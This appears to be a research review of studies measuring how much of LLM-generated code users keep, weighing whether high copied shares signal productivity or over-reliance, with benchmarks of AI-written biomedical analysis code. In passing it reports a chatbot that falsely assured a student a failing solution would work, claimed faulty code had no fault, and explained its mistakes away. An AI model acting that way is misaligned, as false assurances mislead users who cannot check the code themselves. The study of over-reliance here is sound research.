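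At least three of the five authors also have a commercial interest in such tools. Wang has been a co-founder and the head of AI of Keiji AI since 2025. Sunlab, Jimeng Sun's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, lists Sun as another co-founder. *BioDSA-1K*, a related paper from 2025, lists the company as an affiliation for Wang, Danek and Sun. Keiji AI sells TrialMind, a platform that offers the AI agents from this line of research to people who don't code. The company seems to have started after the user study, so it is unlikely to have shaped the design. But by the time of the journal article, it gave the authors a reason to favor the productivity reading, so a replication by an unconnected group would help.

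### Who and what the numbers leave out

The copy ratios include only passing solutions, so they leave out any task a participant gave up on because the LLM's code kept failing. This probably raises the ratios for participants who could not program, because they would mostly finish tasks where the LLM got the code right, with or without repairs. A skilled participant could fix a failing script by rewriting it, which would lower the ratio. A group's median therefore depends partly on who was able to finish.

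In Study 1, the median ratio for Hard tasks was 0.96. In the benchmark, the LLMs solved only 5% to 15% of Hard tasks at their first attempt, so most participants could not have passed by submitting the first reply. The high ratio suggests that they had the LLM make the repairs, or found small edits that were enough. The difference matters for checking, because a participant usually has to find the faulty line to fix a script with a small edit, but can request a repair by sending little more than the error message. Wang and colleagues logged both the requests and the code, so their data might separate the two explanations, but the medians do not.

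The LLMs are also old. The six in the preprint's benchmark include GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. BioDSA's *DSWizard*, a later agent from the same project, plans an analysis before it writes the code. It passed 90% of the Easy and 76% of the Medium Python tasks at its first attempt, compared with 40% to 80% and 15% to 40% for the preprint's LLMs. If fewer scripts fail the tests, participants have fewer reasons to change them, so the same five people would probably submit a larger share of unchanged code today, even if they were just as careful.

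Wang and colleagues also warn that data scientists might use the platform very differently, because they are better at coding and know less about medicine. The five doctors may differ from one another too. Each contributed perhaps 20 to 30 submissions, so one person's habits, such as always rewriting the plotting code, would affect many submissions. Results for each participant would show whether all five kept most of the LLM's code, or three kept nearly everything and two rewrote half of it.

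Finally, the study does not record whether anyone read the code. The platform displayed it, and participants could switch between the code and its results. Wang and colleagues describe tracking two actions, requests for new code and requests for improvements, but these happen before or after a participant would read a script. Someone who studied every line, found nothing wrong and submitted the script would have the same copy ratio as someone who ran and submitted it without reading it.

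## What logs of students and developers show

Other researchers have logged more of what happens between the model's reply and the submission. Their users were mostly programming students and software developers, and many used models that are now old. But these logs cover far more people than the five medical researchers, and some record what users did when the model's code failed.

### Beginners with a chatbot that usually failed

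In late 2023, Rahe and Maalej gave first-semester students at the University of Hamburg an exercise chosen because their chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, could rarely solve it. In Java, a variable can hold `null`, meaning that it refers to nothing, and a program crashes if it tries to use such a variable as though something were there. The students received code that failed to guard against this in one place. In the main problem, they had to find that place and write a function that triggered the crash. Passing in `null` wherever possible did not work, so they had to trace what the code did. In a second, easier problem, they added the missing check.

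The chatbot produced 80 solutions to the main problem, of which about seven (8.8%) were correct, and 13 solutions to the second problem, of which 10 were correct.

The chatbot was optional, and 14 of the 37 students never used it. The other 23 usually began on their own and sent their first message after about six minutes on average. None of them submitted generated code as their first attempt, although 15 later submitted something very close to the chatbot's code. Rahe and Maalej conclude that most of these students turned to the chatbot for code after failing to solve the problem themselves, and had not set out to cheat.

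In the medical study, a solution had to pass every test before it could be submitted. The Hamburg students instead submitted by pressing a "Check" button, which compiled their code, ran the tests and immediately showed any errors. They could do this as often as they liked without a penalty, so submitting was a way of testing, and a student who submitted the chatbot's code may only have wanted to find out whether it worked. They made about 13 attempts each on the main problem. Two-thirds of these attempts did not compile, and another 22% failed because the code ran without an error, when the task was to cause one.

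Once students had some generated code, their submissions had an average similarity to that code of 0.65 on the main problem and 0.66 on the second. Of the changes that Rahe and Maalej labeled by hand, 54.3% were full copies of the generated code, 13.6% used only an approach from it, 11.1% used only a piece of syntax, and 2.5% followed a written explanation. The remaining 18.5% had no visible connection to the chatbot.

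These percentages are consistent with 44 full copies among 81 changes, while the students made 556 submissions in total. The 54.3% is therefore the share of full copies among the changes students made just after the chatbot gave them code, not among all their submissions.

Many students then got stuck in a cycle. They submitted code that failed, pasted the error message or the exercise into the chatbot, asked for a solution, submitted that and got another error. Of the 23 chatbot users, 18 completed at least one step of this cycle, asking for code after their own attempt failed. Fewer than half went on to submit one near-copy of the chatbot's code after another, but those who did often did so several times. Two students each asked for a fix 13 times.

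The chatbot explained nearly all of its solutions without being asked, but the explanations were of limited use when the solutions were wrong. Students sent only two messages during the experiment asking it to explain an answer they had found to be incorrect. In one session, the chatbot claimed that the faulty code had no fault and that the exercise had no solution. The student decided that the study was a psychological trick and quit.

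Still, some chatbot users must have worked out at least part of the answer themselves. Of the 37 students, 23 solved both problems. Only 14 students avoided the chatbot, so at least nine of those who solved both had used it, but it had produced only about seven correct solutions to the main problem. The average similarity of 0.65 covers both these students and those who kept resubmitting the chatbot's mistakes.

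The chatbot also changed how students revised their work. Without it, they mostly made small repairs, and consecutive submissions were 82% similar on average. When they used it between submissions, the average similarity was 64%, and they were more willing to discard their earlier work. In 62% of the cases where the chatbot had generated code, the new submission was closer to that code than to the student's previous attempt.

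Similar jumps appear in a much larger set of submissions that has no record of what a model wrote. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,066 submissions to one unchanged assignment in a cloud computing course over ten semesters. The average number of lines changed per submission almost tripled between fall 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and spring 2025. The course banned AI help on this assignment. The timing and the longer programs are consistent with copying from LLMs, but the researchers cannot tell which students used one or how much of its output they kept.

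### Younger learners with a model that usually succeeded

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, an older paper, shows what beginners did with a model that mostly worked, unlike the one the Hamburg students used. In its experiment, 33 young learners could use OpenAI's Codex to write short Python programs.

Few of the programs were close to the average similarity of 63%. The learners submitted the generated code unchanged in 503 of the 1,015 tasks for which they used Codex. If those count as 100% similar, the others must average about 27%. The learners also differed widely, even though none had used a text-based programming language before. Fourteen of the 33 submitted generated code unchanged for more than half of their tasks, while ten did so for fewer than four of the 45.

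Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues (2023) went through the same logs by hand in *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks*. They found no problems in 81% of the 1,666 pieces of code that Codex generated. In 400 tasks, learners pasted in the task description, got a full solution and submitted it without writing any code. They skipped testing in only 17 of these tasks. The programs were short and the expected output was known, so running one could reveal a good deal about whether it was correct.

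Programs that came from a single AI request averaged 96% for correctness, compared with 63% for those that learners wrote entirely by hand. When learners then had to modify each program without AI help, they averaged 62% after a single request and 73% after manual coding. Learners chose their own approach for each task, so the difference may partly reflect which learners chose which approach, and for which tasks. But it is consistent with people finding it harder to change code they did not write.

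Learners' edits to the model's code lower the copied share whether they improve the code or break it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues counted 175 cases in which learners correctly adapted the model's code to the task, and 57 in which they broke correct code and could not repair it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Observing Without Doing*, recorded the screens of 14 students in introductory courses as they worked on three C++ tasks. All had recently used AI for coursework, and they could use any resource. Nine used an LLM on a familiar exercise, writing a program to find the largest of several numbers, and none of those nine asked it to write the code. Twelve used one on a countdown timer, which required a delay function their courses had not covered, and students often asked for code early in that task. Across the session, 11 of the 14 asked for a complete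 solution at least once, and 11 copied code directly.

Javahar and colleagues found a similar trend among ten CodeWhisperer users, nine of them graduate students. They measured the share of code lines participants had inserted or pasted that remained in the final file. It rose from 39% in basic Python tasks to 58% in file-handling tasks and 65% in the hardest set, which involved the operating system. They suggest that participants grew more confident in the tool. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the effect of harder tasks can't be separated from that of practice.

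The medical researchers' copied share, by contrast, was consistently high on easy tasks and varied widely on harder ones. These results are compatible if the copied share depends on both how much help the user needs and how often the model succeeds. The young learners needed more help with loops than with the basics, and Codex could usually write a loop, so copying increased. The LLMs in the medical study failed most hard tasks at the first attempt, so participants had to get the code repaired or write some of it themselves. In Hamburg, the students needed help that the chatbot could not give, and many copied its code anyway until it failed the tests. If this is right, better models should raise the copied share most on tasks that users find hard.

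### Developers tend to keep nearly everything or nothing

Experienced developers often keep generated code whole, as beginners do, though beginners might do so because they can't edit it. Liang and colleagues followed 5,831 code completions that 1,141 developers had accepted in their editors, and recorded 53,614 pairs of code versions before and after an edit. Data analysis and visualization was the most common type of work they identified. The completions came from 20 models, mostly from 2024.

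The developers usually left a completion almost intact or deleted it. They abandoned 31% of completions within the first 15 minutes. In 36% of the final versions, the developer had added less than 5% of the code. Of the edited versions, 56% changed what the code did, while 10% only adjusted names or values.

Part of the gap in the middle may come from the heavily rewritten versions that the software drops. The study also leaves out every completion that a developer rejected immediately, so a developer who rejects nine suggestions and keeps the tenth unchanged would look like one who accepts every suggestion.

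Baumann and colleagues found an even sharper split among open-source developers who used coding agents. Agents wrote about half of the committed lines on average, but only 33.9% of sessions had a real mix of human and agent code. In 41.1%, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, and in 25.0% it wrote none, because the developer used it for something else, such as explaining existing code. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

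Baumann and colleagues call those sessions "vibe coding" because of who wrote the lines, whether or not the developer read the code. An LLM that sorted the sessions by user behavior put 36.7% of them in a category for users who meticulously correct the agent's output. Those users told the agent what to correct, and the agent made the changes. The log attributes the corrected lines to the agent, so a developer can find many faults even when 100% of the code is attributed to the agent.

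Developers also kept a larger share of the agent's lines in these sessions (65.0%) than in the mixed ones (55.9%). The researchers note that the agent may have produced better code or the users may have looked at it less closely. Better code seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an automatic scanner found about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per committed line in the code from these sessions as in code that developers and agents had written together.

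Zhang and colleagues, who collected the 40 sessions used to test Editrail, report the widest range between individuals. Twenty people spent 20 minutes on each of two Python tasks, a gradebook and a hospital appointment system, with GitHub Copilot to help them. The share of edits that involved AI ranged from 4.47% to 98.70%, with a mean of 23.22%. The person at 98.70% accounts for much of this range, and without them the mean would be about 19%.

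The researchers also created some of the variation on purpose. They told ten participants to use AI freely and the other ten to use it only when stuck, to get varied sessions for testing their system. Participants had between under three months and nine years of programming experience, but the researchers did not set out to compare experience levels, so we can conclude little about skill from that range.

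The AI share probably includes people's corrections to AI code. Autocompleted code made up 14.91% of all edits, people's own edits to AI code 7.25% and direct pastes 1.31%. These add up to 23.5%, which is close to the reported mean. If corrections are included, someone who carefully reworks the AI's code raises their AI share, whereas the same work would lower a copy ratio.

### What happens to the code later

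Most of these logs cover only minutes or hours, but *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (Wittig, Mailach and colleagues, 2026) followed generated code for up to four months. In the study, 64 third-semester computer science students built a web application in teams during the winter of 2023–24, using a chatbot based on GPT-4. One group had a plain version, and the other two had versions that gave the model more context or offered the student advice.

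The researchers picked 150 conversations in which the chatbot had written code and searched the projects for that code. The students had committed generated code from 46% of the conversations in the plain group, and from 68% and 52% in the other two. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Over the rest of the project, the teams changed 74% of the generated lines they had committed, after about 15 days on average.

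The copied share could therefore have been very high if measured on the day of the commit, and much lower if measured at the end of the project. Teams rewrite working code to add features as web applications grow, so the later changes do not show that the original code was wrong. But some students complained about its quality, and one called a part of the application that fellow students had built with the chatbot "practically unmaintainable".

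The web teams had to run their application and build on it for months, which gave them many chances to come across faults. Much analysis code is not reused like this. The kidney doctor may run the forty lines once, copy the hazard ratio into a paper and never open the file again.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table sets the main results side by side, with the medical study for comparison.

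| Study | Users | AI tool | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5 medical researchers | Chat platform with LLMs | Tokens in passing submissions that match the LLM's code | About 80% |
| Rahe and Maalej | 23 beginners who used the chatbot | GPT-3.5 chatbot | Similarity of attempts at the main problem to generated code | 0.65 on average |
| Rahe and Maalej | The same | The same | Reviewed changes that copied the generated code in full | 54.3% |
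| *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* | 33 learners aged 10 to 17 | Codex | Line-by-line similarity of final code to generated code | 63% on average |
| Javahar and colleagues | 10 computer science students | CodeWhisperer | Inserted or pasted code lines still in the final file | 39%, 58% and 65% in three task sets |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 people with mixed experience | GitHub Copilot | Edits that involved AI | 4% to 99%, mean 23% |
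| Liang and colleagues | 1,141 developers | Code completion with 20 models | Accepted completions abandoned within 15 minutes | 31% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers | Coding agents | Committed lines that an agent wrote | 55.3% |
| Baumann and colleagues | The same | The same | Agent-written lines that reached a commit | 59.4% |
| Wittig and colleagues | 64 computer science students | GPT-4 chatbot | Committed AI lines that the team later changed | 74% |

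The table does not show that the medical researchers copied more than the beginners, or the beginners more than the developers, because some of its percentages are shares of the user's code and others are shares of the AI's. This difference is why the script in the earlier worked example scored both 88% and 73%.

The studies also measure code at different stages. Rahe and Maalej include failed attempts, Wang and colleagues count only solutions that passed, and Wittig and colleagues look at what became of the code weeks later. A high number in the medical study means that users kept the AI's code, while a high number in the web project means that they changed it.

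The groups would not be comparable even if the studies used the same unit. The Hamburg exercise was designed to be hard for the chatbot, while Codex could do most of the young learners' tasks. Liang and colleagues start from code that a developer had already accepted. To compare doctors with developers, researchers would have to give both groups the same tasks and the same model, and none of these studies did.

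### What the logs suggest about skill

A high share of copied code is not a reliable sign of low skill. In many sessions, developers who can program let agents write practically all the code. Among young learners with equally little experience, some hardly ever submitted unmodified LLM code, while others did so most of the time. In Hamburg, students who found the course easier were more likely to finish the exercise. They also tended to ask the chatbot for complete solutions more often, although that link was too weak to rule out chance. Students who regularly used AI tools asked for code more and for background information less, so habit may matter as much as ability.

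Skill probably makes more difference to what people can do when the code fails. The developers could edit a completion, or delete it and write their own code. Many of the Hamburg beginners could only ask the chatbot again, and they kept going because the tests behind the "Check" button showed each time that the code was still wrong. Without those tests, they would have had much less reason to doubt the chatbot's first answer.

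Apart from the medical researchers, everyone in the table was learning to program or already doing it. Logs of non-programmers who use agents or app builders would be more relevant to the kidney doctor, but the agent sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected come from open-source developers. Most non-programmers can't edit the code they get, so their copied shares are probably even closer to all or nothing, though this is a guess until someone publishes logs of their work.

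## What a high copied share does and does not show about checking

An 80% copied share does not show that users failed to check the code, because users who check code change it only if they find something wrong. If the kidney doctor goes through the forty lines with a statistician and they find no fault, the doctor will use the code as it is.

Copying a script is a sign of poor checking only if the script was wrong. To judge a user's checking from the copied share, we also need to know how often the model makes mistakes.

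### Two users and 100 scripts

Suppose two users each get 100 scripts from an LLM, and 90 of them are correct. Both users leave correct scripts alone and change any script in which they notice an error. The careless user notices 20% of the errors, so he changes 2 of the 10 wrong scripts and leaves 98 scripts unchanged, 8 of them wrong. The careful user notices 90%, so she changes 9 and leaves 91 unchanged, 1 of them wrong. The table also covers a better model that gets 99 scripts right.

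| Correct scripts out of 100 | Errors the user notices | Scripts left unchanged | Wrong scripts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20% | 98 | 8 |
| 90 | 90% | 91 | 1 |
| 99 | 20% | 99.8 | 0.8 |
| 99 | 90% | 99.1 | 0.1 |

The general formula is:

unchanged share = 1 − (1 − correct share) × detection rate

The gap between the two users shrinks in proportion to the model's error rate, from 7 percentage points to 0.7. The careless user still accepts eight times as many wrong scripts as the careful one, but this difference is now very hard to detect from the unchanged share. A researcher would need about 160 scripts from each user to tell them apart with the first model, and about 1,750 with the second, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power). The five medical researchers submitted at most about 150 solutions in total.

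The copy ratio is even less sensitive because it counts tokens, and most of a corrected script still matches the model's version. In the earlier worked example, correcting the patient count left a ratio of 0.88. Even with one script in ten wrong, if every correction were that size, the careless user would average 0.998 and the careful one 0.989.

A single unchanged script is weak evidence that its user was careless, unless the script is known to be wrong. Suppose a researcher initially thinks the script is equally likely to have come from either user. With the first model, learning that the user left it unchanged raises the probability that it came from the careless user from 50% to only 52%. If the researcher also knows that the script was wrong, the probability is 89%. With the better model, these probabilities are 50.2% and 89%.

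The detection rate can be calculated from the unchanged share only if the error rate is known. For a user who leaves 98 of 100 scripts unchanged, the detection rate is 20% if 90 scripts were correct, 40% if 95 were, and 100% if 98 were. When users leave more scripts unchanged than were correct, the number of wrong scripts they accepted must be at least the difference between those two counts.

A copied share resembles what Raees and Papangelis (2026) call an agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which people agree with an AI's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, they reviewed 22 studies, eight of which reported one. They point out that it does not show whether people were right to agree, which depends on whether the advice was correct. In 20 of the studies, participants made their own decision before they saw the advice, so researchers could see who gave up a right answer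 for a wrong one. This is harder to see with code, because the kidney doctor has no script of their own to compare with the LLM's.

### The doctors and the students

In the medical study, test cases showed every participant when a solution was wrong, so participants would have detected nearly every error the tests could find. Careless and careful participants would have had to change the same scripts. Their copy ratios could still differ because of programming skill or because some preferred to edit by hand rather than ask for repairs, but we could learn very little from those ratios about how alert each person was.

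The tests also caught errors that participants could easily have missed. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, most of the LLMs' wrong solutions ran but failed the tests. Without the tests, a participant would have seen normal-looking output from many of these scripts.

Some failures could also be fixed without a person understanding the code. In another part of the benchmark, the researchers gave the LLMs the test results and error logs and had them revise their solutions up to five times. The LLMs then solved roughly 60–80% of the Easy Python tasks, 40–50% of the Medium ones and 20–25% of the Hard ones.

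The Hamburg students were in the opposite situation, because about 91% of the chatbot's solutions to their main problem were wrong. With such a model, the careless user in the example would leave 82 of 100 solutions unchanged and the careful one only 18, so the copied share should be a good indicator of how carefully users check. But many of the students submitted the chatbot's code to test it.

Rahe and Maalej interpret the most common copying pattern as work avoidance. They also think that some students could not recognize when the chatbot was unable to help. This seems right for students who kept resubmitting its code after repeated failures, but a single copied attempt is weak evidence of this. The chatbot's replies may have made it harder for students to give up on it. It apologized for its mistakes or explained them away in ten sessions, up to 14 times in one session, and Rahe and Maalej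 suggest that this may have kept students' trust high. It also assured one student that a solution would work after the tests had already rejected it. The kidney doctor might get the same assurance and have no test result to contradict it.

### Why a low share is no proof of checking

Users can change code for reasons unrelated to errors. If the careless user renames variables in one script out of ten, he leaves about 88 unchanged. The careful user leaves 91 unchanged, so by this measure the careless user looks more careful.

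Edits can also follow from a misunderstanding. The Hamburg student who pasted a corrected function body under the old first line got an error message but looked for the fault in the wrong place. The student then asked for several unrelated changes, and submitted the right answer nine minutes after first receiving it.

An experiment with a coding agent gives more direct evidence that changing the AI's code is different from understanding it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half of them used an agent that edited their files directly, and afterwards everyone answered questions about their own code. The researchers also logged what the agent users did with each proposed edit:

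| What the user did with the agent's edits | Users who did this at least once | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Sent another request, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 0.62 |
| Changed the code by hand or rejected the edits | 15 | 0.66 |
| Accepted all the edits with one click | 20 | 0.66 |
| Accepted the edits file by file | 7 | 0.78 |

People who overrode the agent understood their code no better than those who accepted everything with one click. Those who accepted edits file by file scored highest on comprehension, although accepting edits this way would leave their copied share at 100%. However, this group also knew more about web programming beforehand, the groups were small, and one person could be in several of them. Comprehension also differs from checking, since someone can test a program without understanding how it works.

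Code can also be entirely the model's even when the user has checked it carefully. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience work with coding agents. Nine reviewed every change the agent made. When something needed fixing, four of the nine edited the code themselves, and one said this saved having to re-explain everything later. The other five told the agent to fix it, one of them to keep everything in the chat's context. Only the repairs made by hand would lower the copied share, though all nine had read the code.

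Three other developers, all working on unfamiliar tasks, also had the agent make the repairs. They did not necessarily read the code, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's output. Their copied share would be similar to that of the five who read every change.

As agents write more of the code, the copied share approaches 100% however much people check it. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. That increase doesn't show whether the reviews became stricter, became laxer or stayed the same.

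In companies, someone other than the submitter also does much of the checking. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of updates for revision. A log of only the submitter's edits would leave out this review, though the kidney doctor may not have a reviewer.

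### The case for productivity

The best argument for reading a high copied share as a sign of productivity is that a useful tool produces code people can keep. Doctors have no reason to rewrite a correct script just to show they were paying attention, and keeping it saves them work. A low copied share would have meant that the LLM's code needed a lot of work or that the participants didn't want it. The submitted code also passed its tests, so the participants were not just accepting whatever the LLM wrote.

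*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) supports this view by defining reliance on an LLM as appropriate if the user achieves the desired outcome. If that outcome is code that passes the tests, every copied solution in the medical study is an example of appropriate reliance.

This reading assumes that the code people keep is correct, and that getting it from an LLM, including prompting, repairs and checking, takes less time than the alternative. In the medical study, the tests largely ensure that the first assumption holds, so the result does not apply to the kidney doctor, who has no tests. The second assumption is plausible but untested.

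Studies that measure productivity directly find gains. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users finished the game faster and more accurately than students whose chatbot gave only short, generic snippets. Chen and Stratton found that AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry through to firms' software output. For agents, they attribute this to the extra work of reviewing code. Someone who skipped the review would avoid that work and look more productive, at least until an error appeared.

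### The case for over-reliance

The case for over-reliance rests on what the medical researchers would probably have done without the tests. The LLMs often failed at the first attempt, most of the wrong code ran anyway, and some participants may not have been able to read it. People who kept around 80% of the code when tests exposed its errors would presumably have kept at least as much without them, including some of those errors. Even a conscientious doctor who can't read Python may have no way to notice that a script counts tissue samples instead of patients.

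People who can read code also accept faulty code from AI. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, and 99.1% had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. Since this happens to professionals, doctors are unlikely to do much better.

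The 99.1% covers everything a developer has ever accepted, so it could be that high even if developers check carefully. The careful user in the example accepts one wrong script for every 100 she receives, and after about 460 scripts, 99% of people like her would have accepted at least one. The survey therefore shows that missing errors is a normal part of using these tools, but not how often it happens.

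The medical study is itself evidence of over-reliance only if users accepted wrong code, and the tests ruled this out for every error they could detect. The claim of over-reliance is then a prediction about other settings, and it assumes that the model makes errors there too and that users have no other check that would catch them. Both assumptions may well be true for the kidney doctor, but they need their own evidence.

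The two sides can also disagree about what over-reliance means. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition from earlier work that counts accepting a wrong suggestion as over-reliance only if the person would have made a better choice alone. By that definition, a doctor who accepts a wrong analysis from an LLM has not over-relied if they could not have done the analysis at all, or would have made a worse mistake in a spreadsheet. That may be a fair way to judge the doctor's decision to use an LLM, but the hazard ratio is still wrong.

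### What a log would have to record

The most useful record would show how often users keep the model's code when it is wrong and how often they keep it when it is right. The second rate is needed because someone who rewrites everything would also rewrite the wrong scripts, even without checking them. In the example, the careless user keeps 80% of wrong scripts and the careful one keeps 10%, and this gap stays the same however good the model is. About ten wrong scripts from each user would usually be enough to tell them apart. But if the model is right 99% of the time, a researcher would have to collect about 1,000 scripts from each user to get ten wrong ones, so planting errors is more practical.

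Liu and colleagues did this with non-programming tasks. They gave 77 people a chatbot that supplied plausible but false information while they ranked survival equipment, summarized an article and planned a trip. In the trip task, people who over-relied heavily on the chatbot tended to copy and paste five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs without editing them. Those who relied on it less copied one to three times and sometimes revised the text. Copying went with over-reliance here, as expected from the arithmetic when the output contains errors.

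This copying pattern appeared in only one of the three tasks, and it came from an exploratory search through many groups of similar behavior. The chatbot was also instructed to defend its false claims, so asking "are you sure?", an obvious check for a non-expert, could not work. An experiment with analysis code should let the model respond to such questions as it normally would.

A log should also record which data the user ran the code on. Running the forty lines on all 300 patients produces a hazard ratio that the doctor can't verify. Running the survival curve code on the earlier four-patient example, where the right answer after three years is 37.5%, would expose the misread column. A log that recorded only whether the code crashed would show both as successful runs.

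Measuring reading time would also help, at least for people who can read code. In Latif and colleagues' survey, developers who said they read AI code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, although this is a correlation between self-reports. Researchers could measure reading with scrolling, cursor movements and the time a script stays on screen. But the user may be away while the script is open, and a doctor who doesn't know Python can look at it for ten minutes and learn nothing. Liu and colleagues found a group who paused for a long time before questioning the chatbot, then adopted its wrong answer anyway. A reading timer would also miss other kinds of checking. Some students in Balepur and colleagues' study saw no need to read the agent's changes because they could check the result by previewing the website.

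Finally, researchers need to know what prompted each change. If a user runs a script, sees 10,945 patients and writes "some patients have several samples, count each patient once", the request shows that the user found the error, even if the model writes the whole correction. If the user only pastes in an error message, the computer detected the error. Balepur and colleagues sorted 152 requests to their agent by type. About 79% copied the task's requirements, while only 4% described a problem, such as the game showing only one player. A similar analysis of the requests in the medical study might show who found the errors there.

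Even a log with all of this would not record a conversation with a statistician or a comparison with the clinic's own patient list. To learn about those, researchers would have to ask users what they had checked, preferably right after each submission.

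## Errors in AI-written analysis code and whether non-experts notice them

In the earlier example of a careless and a careful user, the model's error rate and the number of errors each user notices were assumptions. Benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers, give a rough idea of the error rate, although it varies greatly with the task. Small experiments give some evidence on what people notice.

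### Wrong code that runs

Wang and colleagues built BioDSBench, the benchmark for their user study, from 39 published studies whose patient data are in a public cancer database. It has 293 tasks, 128 in Python and 165 in R, ranging from summaries of patients' characteristics to survival curves. For each task, an LLM receives a question, usually 50 to 100 words long, and a description of the data tables, some of which have thousands of columns.

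In a 2024 evaluation of six LLMs, most solved 40% to 80% of the Easy Python tasks at the first attempt, 15% to 40% of the Medium tasks and 5% to 15% of the Hard ones. A solution counted only if it passed every test. Giving a model five attempts raised the chance that at least one was right, but a user without the tests would not know which one.

The researchers sorted the wrong solutions into six types. The last column of the table is an estimate of what a user without the tests would see.

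| Error type | What went wrong | What the user would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failure | The code ran but failed a test | A normal-looking result |
| Data misoperation | The code misused the data, for example by selecting a column that doesn't exist | An error message |
| Package misuse | The code called a software library incorrectly or failed to load it | An error message |
| Instruction misfollow | The model mixed text into the code or refused to answer | No usable script |
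| Invalid syntax | The code broke the rules of the language | An error message |
| Timeout | The code took too long | No result |

Most of the wrong solutions ran but failed a test. Some of these may have contained a correct analysis, because the tests also check details such as column names and the choice of plotting tool. The share of silent errors is therefore somewhat lower than the share of test failures, but the six types don't show by how much.

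When the LLMs revised their code using error logs, they fixed many of the crashes, so test failures made up a larger share of the remaining errors. A doctor who keeps pasting in error messages until the code runs may get the same result, because this process removes the visible errors first.

In other tasks, most failures are easy to see. In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) asked eight older LLMs to write both R and Python code for each of four kinds of prediction, such as how far along a pregnancy is from gene activity in the mother's blood. Only 21 of the 64 scripts completed the task, 14 in R and 7 in Python, and four of the models produced no working code. The failures the researchers describe were crashes, which happened when scripts tried to load libraries that don't exist, couldn't download the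 data or selected missing variables.

Of the scripts that ran, the best one on each task predicted about as accurately as the median team in an earlier contest on the same data, or better. Sarwal and colleagues could measure this because they had held back cases with known outcomes, and the same test would have revealed a model that predicted badly.

A wrong analysis can also end in a plainly worded conclusion that the user has no reason to question. In *BioDSA-1K*, Wang and colleagues had agents built on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, decide whether patient data supported 1,029 hypotheses from published research. Depending on the agent and the type of study, the agents accepted roughly 5% to 16% of the false hypotheses and rejected 9% to 19% of the true ones. A hypothesis counted as true if the original paper reported it as a finding, so a few of these apparent errors may be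 mistakes in the original papers.

### What current models get right

Scores on BioDSBench have risen a lot since 2024. The DSWizard agent passed 90% of the Easy Python tasks and 76% of the Medium ones, as mentioned earlier, and about half of the Hard ones. BioDSA gives two figures for the Hard tasks on the same page, 48% and 55%, and even the lower one is far above the 13% that another coding agent scored in the same comparison.

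On some other benchmarks, the best models now get most answers right. One is BioMysteryBench, which has agents investigate real biological datasets (Anthropic, *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*). In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard in Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), with 81% of answers correct.

Some low scores on older benchmarks were partly due to flawed questions. Agents first answered about 17% to 21% of the open questions correctly in BixBench, a set of biological data-analysis problems. Curators then removed or revised ambiguous questions, and Zhang's *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports that 2026 agents get nearly all of the remaining 50 right.

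Agents do much worse when they carry out a whole study. Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) has 20 tasks, each drawn from a published paper. A scientist sets the objective and a general plan, and the agent has to turn raw data into the paper's main tables and other outputs. The best model in late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 0.52 out of 1 on average, at a cost of about $59.

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) split 97 such studies into 662 steps and gave agents one step at a time. With partial credit, the best of 12 models, Anthropic's Opus 5, averaged 0.57, or 0.67 when the agent was told that an answer was wrong and could retry. Excluding multiple-choice steps, where agents could guess, only 15% to 24% of first attempts scored at least 0.7, depending on the model. Every model did worse on steps that built on its own earlier answers.

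The answer keys for these two benchmarks come from published papers, which may be a weakness. Li and Ho (2026), in *GeneBench-Pro*, point out that real data often allow several defensible analyses, so a benchmark may count a reasonable choice as an error, and the risk grows with the number of steps in the analysis. They therefore wrote 129 problems with simulated data, so that they know the right answer, and checked that plausible but wrong methods give clearly different answers.

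Agents still fail most of these problems, so unclear answer keys can't fully explain low scores on long analyses. The best model in Li and Ho's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, solved 31.5%. The newer GPT-6 Astra solves 37.1%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Source | What the agent does | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Investigates a real biological dataset | 81% of answers correct | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
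| Shaked and Nagisetty | Carries out a study one step at a time | 0.57 out of 1, with partial credit | Claude Opus 5 |
| Edison Scientific | Carries out a study from a general plan | 0.52 out of 1, with partial credit | Gemini 4 Argon |
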